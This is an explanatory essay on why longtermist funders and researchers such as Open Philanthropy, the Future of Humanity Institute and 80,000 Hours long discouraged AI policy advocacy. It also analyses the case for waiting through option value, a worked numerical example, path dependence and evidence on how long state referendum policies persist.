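# From caution to urgency: how longtermists changed their minds about AI policy advocacy

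## Who gave the advice, and what counts as advocacy

Between about 2015 and 2022, the people who funded and studied work on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence mostly advised one another, and would-be members of their community, against pressing governments for specific AI laws. In 2022 and 2023, much of this community began to press for such laws. Both the advice and the change of mind came from a small group with unusual moral commitments.

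Most of its members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out what helps others most and do it. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) traces the movement to Oxford and two philosophers there, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. An early paper by Ord found that health programmes in poor countries differed so widely in cost-effectiveness that a donor who failed to choose among them could easily lose 99% of the good the money might have done. People who start from a result like that will want to compare options before they spend, and their later approach to AI policy seems to reflect the same habit.

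Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Not every effective altruist holds it. The usual argument is that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so anything that could end humanity or permanently limit its potential matters enormously. Longtermists call such dangers existential risks, and many came to rank AI first among them. That gave them an interest in AI governance, which covers the norms, laws, institutions and politics that shape how people develop and use AI, as well as the study of these things. But longtermists care about how a policy such as a licensing law will affect humanity's prospects over a very long time, and nobody can check that within a parliamentary term.

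Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in longtermist circles, guessed in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that "a few thousand" people worldwide would describe themselves as primarily longtermist. He started from an estimate of about 6,500 active effective altruists and a 2019 survey in which 40% of respondents named the long-term future as their top cause. That gives 2,600, though he allowed that the true figure could be higher or lower. For comparison, he cited the roughly 700,000 registered Libertarian voters in the United States. Fewer still had the skills or interest for AI governance, and he wrote that the vast majority of his AI governance grants had supported people who, as far as he knew, had no sympathy with longtermism.

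### The organisations

Open Philanthropy mattered most because it had the money. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, though the older name is the natural one for the years of caution. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that, by the time of the name change, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion across all its causes, which range from malaria to farm animals.

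Its work on AI risk dates from 2015, when the field was tiny. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that worked on the mathematics of AI safety, at about $1 million each. Elon Musk had just given $10 million, about five times their combined annual budgets, to the Future of Life Institute to pass on to researchers.

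In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, announced that the organization planned to make AI risk a major priority. He also gave the field one of its working terms, "transformative AI". *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under its more detailed tests, a system would probably qualify if it could do, without human help, all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that went on to transform the world. It would also probably qualify if it could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, at roughly the cost of hiring people. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons could count too, if they caused a change on that scale. The definition doesn't require AI to resemble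 a human mind or to outperform humans at most things.

People in the field call their estimates of when transformative AI will arrive their timelines. Someone who expects it within a few years has short timelines. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of it within 20 years (by 2036), but stressed that nobody could forecast this with confidence.

The Future of Humanity Institute supplied many of the ideas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he argued that humans might lose control of a machine much more intelligent than themselves. In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined to set up its Governance of AI Program, which grew into the institute's largest team and left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The institute had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. Open Philanthropy became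 its most important funder, and Sandberg records grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant came from what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. But the institute had bad relations with the faculty, which froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

80,000 Hours gives career advice based on the community's thinking. Ben Todd and MacAskill started it in Oxford in 2011 and named it after the rough number of hours in a working life. It offers written guides, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one advice, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving. It has ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, and in early 2025 it shifted most of its effort to AI. 80,000 Hours reports that over 3,000 people have told it they significantly changed their career plans because of its work. Self-reports are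 weak evidence, but even a fraction of 3,000 is a lot of people in a field this size, so its advice about policy work had consequences.

The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, often to individuals or very new projects. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants, totaling just under $35 million according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), or about $43,000 each. In December 2020, five volunteers were choosing the grants. The aims they listed in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything* (2020) included reducing risks from AI and pandemics, as well as work to "promote, implement, and advocate for longtermist ideas". The fund has since closed, and its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, opened in August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*.

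These bodies shared money and sometimes people. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers recalls in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that there were few other grantmakers in AI safety when the fund started in 2017. Would-be advocates who couldn't convince a handful of grantmakers had few other places to ask for a salary. None of this shows that Open Philanthropy dictated anyone's opinion on policy, and Muehlhauser reported in 2021 that the field's veterans agreed on very little.

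### Research, field-building, advice and advocacy

People who argued over whether longtermists should "do policy" often had different activities in mind. Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* opens with a case from nuclear history as an example of what good governance work can achieve. The case also shows how easily these activities overlap.

In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and several colleagues wrote a report for it on who would control the Soviet arsenal, which was policy research. Carnegie's president then arranged a meeting where they briefed two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, on the findings. This was private advice. Later that year Carter helped draft the bill that Nunn and Lugar introduced, and helping to write a bill that one wants to pass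 is advocacy. The resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Somebody must also have done the earlier field-building, by training and employing the people who knew enough to write the report.

Longtermists did all four things before 2022, in very unequal amounts.

Policy research analyses what governments or companies could do, without pressing them to do it. At the Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI projects that can trade safety for speed, and found that a winner-takes-all prize might lead them to rush. Cullen O'Keefe and others worked out a "windfall clause", a mechanism for spreading the benefits of advanced AI widely instead of leaving them with the companies. They published it as a proposal, which is still some way from lobbying for it.

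Field-building means training, funding and placing people so that they can do useful work later. Examples include 80,000 Hours' career advice, Open Philanthropy's fellowship for helping people enter American technology policy, and the institute's Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years in Oxford.

Private advice goes to officials who have asked for it or agreed to listen. Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations, and several junior researchers from the institute worked in government on secondment. Open Philanthropy gave money to the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank that ran AI seminars for congressional and executive-branch staff.

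Advocacy means pressing policymakers or the public for a specific measure, usually through open letters, draft bills, lobbying meetings and press campaigns.

The caution of 2015 to 2022 applied mainly to private advice and advocacy, though not equally to all of it. Muehlhauser sorted Open Philanthropy's interests into two groups, research and "practice and influence", and was willing to fund both. His list of what the foundation supported even included advocacy for the few goals its staff had come to think would make a good outcome more likely. He gave the modest example of greater awareness of how difficult it is to gain high assurance in advanced AI systems. He hesitated over measures such as tighter regulation because he could not tell whether success would help or harm in the long run. On that view, it was useful to tell an official how machine-learning systems fail, but unclear whether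 urging the same official to license AI developers would help.

Some work sits on the boundary between research and advocacy. In 2021 researchers from the institute co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on how the United Kingdom could become more resilient to extreme risks, and a government minister mentioned it favourably in a speech. It was research in form, but plainly written in the hope that the government would act on it. Sandberg also remembers the institute's approach as favouring "a form of advocacy once important insights came about". By this he meant making policymakers, entrepreneurs and the public aware of an issue, which is a looser sense of the word than pressing for a measure. Veterans of those years who say they did advocacy, or avoided it, may mean either.

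Legal constraints mattered as well as strategy. Charity law bars 80,000 Hours from recommending that people work for or donate to particular parties or candidates. *Closing the LTFF* lists non-partisan advocacy and work close to policy among the kinds of grant that took disproportionate time and created legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. A small number of advocacy grants is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the grantmakers thought advocacy unwise.

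The caution was never universal. The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, campaigned publicly during the 2010s. Early in 2015 it asked researchers for proposals on a long list of open questions. One of them, which GiveWell reproduced, was whether some categories of autonomous weapons should be banned. That July the institute published a letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down politicians and students. The institute had ties to the more cautious organizations. Bostrom's researchers received $1.8 million from its first round of grants and took part in its conferences. But its campaign is only a partial counterexample, because autonomous weapons were a nearer and more concrete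 problem than the loss of control over a superhuman machine, and diplomats in Geneva were already discussing them.

### An outline, 2015 to 2026

- January 2015: the Future of Life Institute gathers AI researchers in Puerto Rico and publishes an open letter asking for more safety research.
- May 2016: Open Philanthropy announces that it plans to make AI risk a major priority.
- 2017: Dafoe sets up the Governance of AI Program at Oxford.
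- 2021: Muehlhauser writes that the field's veterans still do not agree on which policy goals would help.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models that several AI safety groups had backed.
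- August 2026: the Long-Term Future Fund announces its closure, and EA Funds launches the Transformative AI Fund.

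## What funders and researchers said about acting too early, 2015 to 2021

### The fear of premature regulation

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* (2016), Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a priority, but warned that it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good. His first example was that efforts to publicize AI risk can lead to crude or inaccurate press stories, which he believed had already happened to some degree. Such stories could increase the risk of "premature and/or counterproductive regulation", which many AI researchers would oppose. Those researchers might then become hostile to any talk of risk, although Karnofsky wanted leading researchers to take a leading part in the work.

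Karnofsky gave two reasons why government regulation of AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or worse. It might slow the development of AI systems, which in his view posed few risks at the time and did significant good. It might also drive research underground or abroad. Neither reason depends on longtermism. He did not argue in this post that an early law would be hard to reverse, though others soon did. His first reason applied to the AI systems of the time, so it would weaken as later systems became more capable of doing harm.

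The worry affected what he was willing to fund. He expected that people paid by Open Philanthropy to think and talk about the misuse of AI would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible, and so to bring on the regulation he feared. But he was still interested in funding some policy work, because AI risk had already received so much attention, some of it exaggerated in his view, that he called premature regulation "already a live risk". He had in mind institutions that could publish credible analysis of whether and when governments should step in. He was open to their concluding that governments shouldn't do so for the foreseeable future, so the research would partly serve to hold regulation off.

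Near the end of the post, Karnofsky listed risks and reservations, most of which concerned wasted effort. He might have overestimated the chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Companies and academics might do all the necessary work without him, or catastrophic accidents might be easy to prevent. His views might come from an "echo chamber" of effective altruists and close advisers. Only his concern about publicity described a way the foundation could make matters worse.

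To hear views from outside their own circle, Karnofsky and his colleagues had asked to talk with 35 AI researchers they didn't already know well, and had spoken with 25 by the time he wrote. They found fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been sceptical declined to talk. Most of the researchers they spoke with had not spent much time on the subject. These conversations are poor evidence of how researchers would have reacted to a campaign for regulation, since Karnofsky wasn't proposing one.

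A year later, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey 2017) described what Open Philanthropy wanted to do instead. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, asked his audience to imagine two worlds. In one, transformative AI arrives somewhat by surprise, when few people have spent their careers thinking about it. In the other, a professional community has existed for years and its members have had time to criticize each other's work. Dewey thought good outcomes were much more likely in the second world, so the basic plan was to build the field. He also reasoned that a funder can at least measure whether a field is growing, whereas nobody can run several experiments on the long-term course of civilization to see which intervention works.

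Dewey granted that growth might be the wrong goal. He was also much less confident about AI strategy, which deals with how governments and companies should act, than about technical research. He said of strategy, "we're not really sure how to build this field". Open Philanthropy had found no academic discipline whose members already had the right mix of knowledge, and he called its strategy work scattered and experimental.

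### Waiting for the research

Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) recommended the same caution to people who wanted jobs in the field. Flynn had been the Future of Humanity Institute's main recruiter for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme, but he stressed that he was writing for himself. He reported a "wide consensus in the community", which he shared, that with a handful of exceptions people should not "act or propose concrete policy in this space prematurely".

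He considered several basic questions open: whether intellectual-property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether there should be a national AI lab, whether the government should spend more on AI research, how it should regulate lethal autonomous weapons, and whether developers should face strict liability for AI accidents, meaning liability without proof of fault. At least one organization in the same circles already had a position on one of these questions. The Future of Life Institute had by then been campaigning against autonomous weapons for two years.

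Flynn blamed the uncertainty on a lack of "disentanglement research" in AI strategy, his makeshift term for work that sorts out vague and tangled questions until other people can study them. He said that Bostrom excelled at it and that he himself had tried and failed, and he thought the talent was rare and hard to spot in advance. He expected this work to lead to researchable questions, then policy recommendations, then a great deal of work for people who could put the policies into effect. Until then, he thought most of those people would find it difficult to contribute directly, however talented they were. He wanted them to wait instead of trying things out, because early choices quickly close off others. For example, he pointed out that it is hard to pass a law that is the exact opposite of one you recently lobbied for.

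Ben Garfinkel, who had commented on a draft, gave an example of the missing groundwork. Nobody had a good list of the paths AI progress might take. AI might improve steadily, as industrial technology did, or jump from roughly present-day systems to ones more capable than humans at nearly everything, but more likely its path would resemble neither. With such a list, people could at least say that a given policy would help in some scenarios and not in others.

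Flynn thought there were three recommendations that one could safely make to governments, or perhaps four:

1. Fund safety research.
2. Commit to a principle that AI should serve the common good.
3. Avoid arms races.
4. Tentatively, fund joint research projects between governments, based in relatively neutral countries, with open membership and a strong commitment to the common good.

One reader of the draft thought even this short list was potentially controversial. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, commented that detailed proposals were unlikely to be robust at that stage. He wrote that everyone "knows" arms races are probably bad, but nobody knew which of the many imaginable ways to avoid one was best. A big new international project might leak information or politicize the issue. Governments could instead subsidize existing developers that opened themselves up to inspection, but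 that would also have drawbacks.

In another endnote, Flynn explained why he distrusted ordinary political instincts here. He had heard thoughtful people argue that openness, antitrust law, government regulation, opposition to autonomous weapons and wide public attention to AI might be bad, and that invasive surveillance, greater corporate concentration and weaker cybersecurity might be good. He found these claims very counter-intuitive, and described the arguments for them as tentative and weak, made while exploring possibilities. Because people can make weak arguments against almost any policy, the list is better evidence of the mood at the time than a reason to wait.

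Flynn cited no survey to show how wide the consensus was. He thanked twelve people for comments on his drafts, among them Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Dafoe, and warned readers not to assume that any of them endorsed the result. His endnotes record several of their disagreements, such as over how central disentanglement research was, but they record no one denying that the consensus existed. A commenter who thought the consensus was mistaken also accepted that it existed. Flynn was probably right about the people around him, but they were a small group.

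Flynn's post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", with no date or reason given. About three years after he published it, a commenter asked whether the research had advanced and whether there was now more room to work on policy, but no reply appears. The label may mean that Flynn no longer supports the advice to wait, but it could also refer to other parts of the post that had become outdated, such as the jobs the institute was trying to fill that autumn.

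### No agreed list of goals

In 2020, Muehlhauser wrote in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* that Open Philanthropy did not know which "intermediate goals" would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI. An intermediate goal is a nearer aim pursued for the sake of the long-run result. One of his examples was tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risks, or might increase them by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards and a less cooperative approach to technology. Another was speeding up AI, which might make politics less zero-sum by increasing economic growth, but would leave less time to develop and test safeguards.

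Muehlhauser was unsure whether anyone could achieve such goals, and whether achieving them would be good or bad in the long run. He called the second problem "sign uncertainty". In his example, $1 million buys a 40% chance of 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of nothing. The expected benefit is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If the chance of nothing is instead 40%, and there is a 20% chance of 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units, at $50,000 each. The grant is still twice as likely to do good as harm, but its expected benefit per dollar is half as large.

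Open Philanthropy made only grants above some threshold of expected benefit per dollar, so a fall like this often ruled a goal out. It could therefore turn down a policy it thought more likely to help than to hurt, because it expected the money to do more good elsewhere. The percentages in the example are invented, and Muehlhauser didn't publish an estimate for tighter regulation or any other real policy. He did report encountering sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some of the foundation's other areas, such as technical alignment research.

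He also admitted that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of goals worth pursuing, because its expectations were still changing so much. He praised some existing work, including analyses of semiconductor supply chains and proposals for cooperation on AI, but presumed that each piece had improved the odds of a good outcome only very slightly, typically with some doubt about whether it had helped or harmed. He opened with the story of the Nunn-Lugar programme, but added in a footnote that he was not suggesting that aggressive AI arms control should be an urgent priority.

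Writing for effective altruists the following year, in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser named three bottlenecks that had kept the foundation from spending on AI governance as quickly as it wanted:

1. Too few longtermists had the right interests, skills and experience.
2. The field lacked the clarity and forecasting ability to know which intermediate goals were worth the money, or even which did more good than harm.
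3. It was difficult to design research that would answer this question if the researchers were not themselves thinking as longtermists.

Each of these problems made the others worse. With a clear list of goals, Open Philanthropy could have funded anyone who pursued them effectively, longtermist or not. But producing the list seemed to require longtermist researchers, who were scarce.

Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, and he found "very little consensus" on which ones were net-positive. They disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe, whether anyone could reliably align a broadly superhuman system built without some fundamentally new insight, and how AI was most likely to cause a catastrophe. He thought there might even be less agreement than a few years earlier,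 perhaps because there were now more veterans with more views. Longtermists working on pandemics had found it easier to agree on a strategy.

Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy didn't require consensus before acting. He still took the disagreement seriously because he thought it reflected a real lack of clarity about fundamental questions, which is hard to resolve with evidence.

In 2017 Flynn had expected research to clear the way for policy. Muehlhauser's account four years later was disappointing by comparison. He wrote that several people, himself included, had attempted such research, and that it wasn't clear the field had much better strategic clarity as a result. Recent work on AI timelines and on the semiconductor industry had helped a little. He believed breakthroughs were still possible within a few years, but he doubted whether anyone could do the long-range forecasting involved,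 and he expected part of the answer to come from "just seeing how things play out in the world". If he was right, it was unclear how long people who followed the advice to wait for research would have to wait.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for instead

Muehlhauser's 2020 post lists every grant that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for AI governance. The list has 37 grants from 2015 to 2020, including 17 from 2020. He guessed that in 22 of them, more than 90% of the money supported governance work. Most recipients were universities, research groups and think tanks. Four of the grants went to the Future of Life Institute, although he put the governance share of each below 35%. Open Philanthropy was evidently willing to fund an organization that also ran campaigns.

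The largest commitment was to a new think tank in Washington, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch it (*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, 2019). Georgetown announced the support on 28 February (Muehlhauser, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, 2019). The grant averaged $11 million a year, about eleven times the Future of Humanity Institute's budget in 2015.

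CSET aimed to give the American government and others nonpartisan technical analysis of new technologies and their consequences for security, starting with AI, and to train people for policy jobs. Its head, Jason Matheny, had directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. Open Philanthropy thought he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. CSET's director of strategy, Helen Toner, had worked at Open Philanthropy.

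Open Philanthropy expected demands for government action to become more frequent if AI research kept moving quickly. Whether such action helped or harmed would depend on details that were difficult to foresee, so it wanted officials to have good advice when they faced those decisions. It agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, that people in national security often focus too much on technological superiority. A country with the best technology can still suffer an accident or get drawn into an arms race. Open Philanthropy therefore hoped to change what officials worried about, though it wasn't asking them to pass any particular law.

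Open Philanthropy had reservations about the grant that echoed Karnofsky's fear of 2016. It worried that heavy government involvement in AI, and especially regulation, "could be premature and might be harmful at this time", and that CSET could bring on such regulation by drawing attention to AI and security. The foundation went ahead because it believed that CSET shared its caution and would communicate carefully. It also conceded that the grant might be premature, since the risks and benefits of advanced AI were still too poorly understood for anyone to be sure of giving useful advice.

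It gave CSET a further $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, bringing the three grants to about $102 million. The grants show how much a funder could spend on policy while it still thought regulation premature. CSET reported that it had grown to more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports, though these figures are little evidence of whether its advice was good.

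Open Philanthropy also gave the Centre for the Governance of AI $2.5 million over two years to do research and develop a "talent pipeline" for the field. In 2021 it set up a fellowship to place people in American policy jobs. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2021) advertised full-time, fully funded posts in executive-branch offices, Congress and think tanks around Washington, for six or twelve months with the chance of a second term. Recent graduates would help with research and expert workshops at think tanks, while people with several years' experience could go into government.

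Applicants had to be sufficiently aligned with Open Philanthropy's longtermist priorities, but they didn't need policy experience. The organizers cared more about personality and communication skills than about knowledge, because they thought it was easier to teach someone how congressional committees work than to change how that person dealt with others. A fellow could succeed without changing any policy. The organizers hoped that some fellows would stay in policy, while others might discover that government didn't suit them and take what they had learned to a technology company or an effective altruist organization.

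Open Philanthropy supported 15 fellows in the first class, who worked on AI or biosecurity. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* puts the cost of the 2022 cohort at $2.87 million, or about $190,000 a fellow, including grants to some host organizations. Open Philanthropy no longer runs the programme.

### Preparing for a short period of action

Flynn and Muehlhauser both argued for training and placing people before there was anything specific to ask for, because the time for action might be short when it came. Flynn wrote in 2017 that there might be "a very narrow window of time" in which the community would need to mobilize a great many people with sophisticated skills. The window would depend on how long the research took and how soon advanced AI arrived. He told readers to build up their qualifications, stay in touch with one another and look for positions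 of influence, above all in the US federal government, even where the odds of getting one were low. He wanted people to learn how to do advocacy before they knew what they would be advocating, and his list of useful careers included lobbying, public relations and party politics.

Muehlhauser called the period "AI crunch time" and defined it as a stretch of one to twenty years in which people might make the decisions that matter most for transformative AI. He guessed that, if it came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to fifteen years. He expected many of the key decisions to fall to technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, and to leading AI companies with access to very large amounts of computing power, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. A few semiconductor firms might matter too.

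Muehlhauser suggested that longtermists prepare by building credibility "over many years of dedicated service" while continuing to study how they could help in different scenarios. At the early end of his range, someone who started in 2021 would have had about four years. He offered no argument for his dates and described his advice as fairly tentative. He also cautioned that many of the most important decisions might come before the crunch began, when they could be hard to recognize.

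## The argument for waiting, premise by premise

Karnofsky, Flynn and Muehlhauser each supplied parts of the case for holding back. Taken together, the parts amount to an argument with five premises:

1. Nobody knows whether most AI policies would do more good than harm in the long run.
2. An early policy is hard to reverse.
3. Waiting will bring knowledge about which policies help.
4. The chance to act will still be there later.
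5. Nobody with worse ideas will fill the gap in the meantime.

If all five premises are true, a group that wants good policy should wait. But most of them can be true to different degrees, so the argument can be strong for one policy and weak for another. Flynn may not have held all five, since his warning of a narrow window for action fits badly with the premise that the chance to act will still be there later.

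### Option value

Much of this argument relies on the idea of option value. According to the EA Forum's *Option value*, the concept comes from finance, and environmental economists use it to measure the value of delaying an irreversible decision. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel, 2017) defines it as the expected value of having a choice available. For example, someone might sensibly support a tax to maintain Sequoia National Park without being sure of ever going there, because being able to go is worth something.

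They define the reversibility of a decision as the inverse of the direct cost of going back, which covers only the switch itself. The direct cost of turning a built-up Sequoia back into wilderness would include demolishing buildings and replanting trees, but not the tax revenue lost from the displaced businesses. If there is no way back, the cost is infinite.

Schubert and Garfinkel were writing about the strategy of the effective altruism movement, not AI law. One of their examples was whether the movement should become explicitly political. An apolitical movement can become political fairly easily if an opportunity requires it, such as a partnership with an influential activist group, but a political movement can't easily become apolitical again and attract the same wide range of recruits. Staying apolitical therefore keeps more choices open, which could justify it even if becoming political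 looked slightly better today. Similarly, a group can wait until next year to ask for an AI law, but may be unable to undo the law once it passes.

The same article explains when this reasoning fails. Reversibility doesn't matter to people who are certain what a strategy is worth, or to people who can never learn more and so would never have a reason to change course. A strategy with a much higher expected value can be worth adopting even if it is irreversible, and option value may matter little if the best opportunities are fleeting. The OECD, in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, also treats the opportunity to learn as a necessary condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

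### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a policy is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100. A group that waits will receive a signal, such as a research result, that is right 80% of the time, and will push for the policy only if the signal is favourable. There is a 40% chance that the policy is good and the signal favourable, which contributes +40, and a 10% chance that the policy is bad but the signal is still favourable, which contributes −10. Otherwise the group does nothing and gets zero. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 30, or 30(1 − d) if d is the chance that the opportunity has gone by then.

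Now suppose the group acts at once and gets the policy adopted. The good case contributes +50. The bad case would contribute −50, but somebody undoes the policy without any loss with probability r, so the expected loss is 50(1 − r). Acting now is worth 50 − 50(1 − r) = 50r.

If r and d are both 0.2, waiting wins by 24 to 10. But fairly modest changes reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Acting now | Waiting |
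|---|---|---|
| None (r = 0.2, d = 0.2) | 10 | 24 |
| The policy is 70% likely to be good | 46 | 40 |
| The chance of undoing a bad policy is 50% | 25 | 24 |
| The signal is right only 60% of the time | 10 | 8 |
| Whenever the opportunity goes, it is because a rival has passed a law worth −80 | 10 | 8 |

Acting now would also win if d rose above two-thirds, which matters to anyone who expects transformative AI soon.

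With even odds and no chance of reversal, acting now is worth zero on average. The example favours waiting because waiting is worth more, but it gives no reason to think that premature action does harm on balance. To conclude that it does, one has to believe that early policies are more often bad than good. Karnofsky came close to this view in 2016, when he expected regulation to be unhelpful or worse.

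The example makes two simplifications. It leaves out the chance of undoing a policy adopted after the wait, which would raise the value of waiting slightly, from 24 to 25.6. More importantly, it assumes the policy is worth as much later as it is now. Michael Aird (2023) points out in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* that delay often reduces the benefits even when the opportunity remains.

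### How uncertain the sign is

In the example, acting now is better than waiting if the policy is more than 64% likely to be good. The premise about ignorance therefore supports waiting only if it means something close to even odds, rather than ordinary doubt.

The best evidence for this premise is the disagreement Muehlhauser found among the field's veterans. If people who have spent years on the question can't agree whether slower AI progress would be good, an outsider shouldn't be confident either. But the premise is about most policies, and an advocate needs only one. If it's reasonably clear whether that one would do good or harm, uncertainty about the others is little reason to wait. Flynn himself made an exception for funding safety research.

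Someone who is 70% sure that a policy is good may also find that equally well-informed colleagues think it harmful. If she treats their disagreement as evidence, her confidence should fall, perhaps below 64%.

### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence means that early choices make some later choices easier and others harder. Lock-in is more extreme and means that an early choice has become very hard to reverse or replace. A law can create path dependence without lock-in. For instance, if a licensing law creates an agency, later governments might find it easier to give that agency new powers than to start afresh, but they could still abolish it.

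In *Path Dependence*, an introduction to the economics of the subject, Puffert uses railway gauges to explain how lock-in can happen. George Stephenson, the British railway pioneer, kept the 4-foot-8½-inch gauge he knew from the coal tramways near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although most engineers have preferred wider tracks. None of the original equipment is still running, but the gauge lasted because new wagons had to fit the old track and a new line was more useful if its trains could run onto neighbouring lines. This made it expensive for any one railway to change on its own.

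A group can lock itself into a poor choice through decisions that each look sensible. In a model by the economist Brian Arthur, which Puffert reproduces, technique A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technique B is worth 4. Both become more valuable as more people adopt them, but B improves faster. After 90 adoptions, A would be worth 19 and B would be worth 31. Newcomers who consider only each technique's current value all choose A, so B never gets enough users to become the better option. The economist Paul David argued that lock-in might also happen before anyone knows what the alternatives are worth, which is close to what Flynn feared for AI policy.

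Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, are much more sceptical. They accept that many early choices last, but point out that some do no harm, such as parting one's hair on the left, and that others turn out badly although nobody could have foreseen it at the time. They doubt that markets often persist in mistakes people could recognize and fix, because somebody usually stands to gain from fixing them. For instance, the maker of technique B could sell it below cost until enough people used it.

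This reassurance is weaker for laws because nobody can displace a law by offering a cheaper competitor, although companies that find a law burdensome have a reason to lobby for its repeal. Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that the self-reinforcing processes economists describe are likely to be common in politics too.

In *How long do policy changes matter*, Freitas-Groff (2023) followed more than 800 policies that American states had put to referendums since 1900, all decided by less than 2.5 percentage points. Policies that barely passed should be much like those that barely failed, so later differences between them probably come from the vote itself. A hundred years later, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed.

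This is good evidence that policies last, though not that they become impossible to remove. Freitas-Groff thinks they last mainly because people stop paying attention after the vote, and he found no sign that policies build up their own support. He found that policies persisted less where they could be expected to attract more interest later, and some hints that they persisted less where there was more room for negotiation. In Congress, failed policies often passed later in a weaker form. A prominent and adjustable AI law might therefore be easier to change than the state referendums suggest.

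### Learning by waiting and learning by acting

Aird argued that waiting can be better than acting now only if people expect to be better informed later or expect the action itself to become more valuable. He thought people usually would be better informed later, though how much better would vary a lot from case to case, and that the action would lose value over time more often than gain it.

In the worked example, waiting is worthwhile only if the signal is right at least 62.5% of the time. Muehlhauser's doubts in 2021 about how much the research had clarified therefore count against waiting. A funder who expects a signal little better than chance shouldn't give up much to get it. But people can also learn without research, by seeing what AI systems do as they become more capable.

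People can learn by acting as well as by waiting. Schubert and Garfinkel note that people tend to improve their estimate of a strategy once they have started on it. A government that has licensed AI developers for two years will know things about licensing that a think tank could hardly have worked out in advance. But it may learn that the licences were a mistake only when it can no longer easily withdraw them.

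An alternative to waiting is to test a policy on a small scale. Schubert and Garfinkel recommend more research and testing when a decision is harder to reverse, and Aird suggests piloting a version that has less upside but is less risky or easier to undo. With AI, this could mean a voluntary reporting scheme, or a law that expires after three years unless the legislature renews it. The worked example allows only a choice between the full policy and nothing, so waiting looks better than it would if such measures were available.

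### Whether the chance lasts, and who else might take it

People who delay advocacy may miss an opportunity that never returns. The referendum study, which provides evidence that bad laws can last, also gives some support to this worry. Many of the policies that barely failed did pass within the next few years or decades, but then the number levelled off, and just over 60% were not in force a century later.

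With these shares in the worked example, r is 0.2 and d is 0.6, so waiting is worth 12 and acting now is worth 10, which is nearly a tie. This is a crude use of the data, because losing a vote is different from choosing to wait, and the policies that disappeared were not all bad ones repealed without loss. But anyone who relies on Freitas-Groff to claim that policy is hard to reverse should also accept what his results imply about delay.

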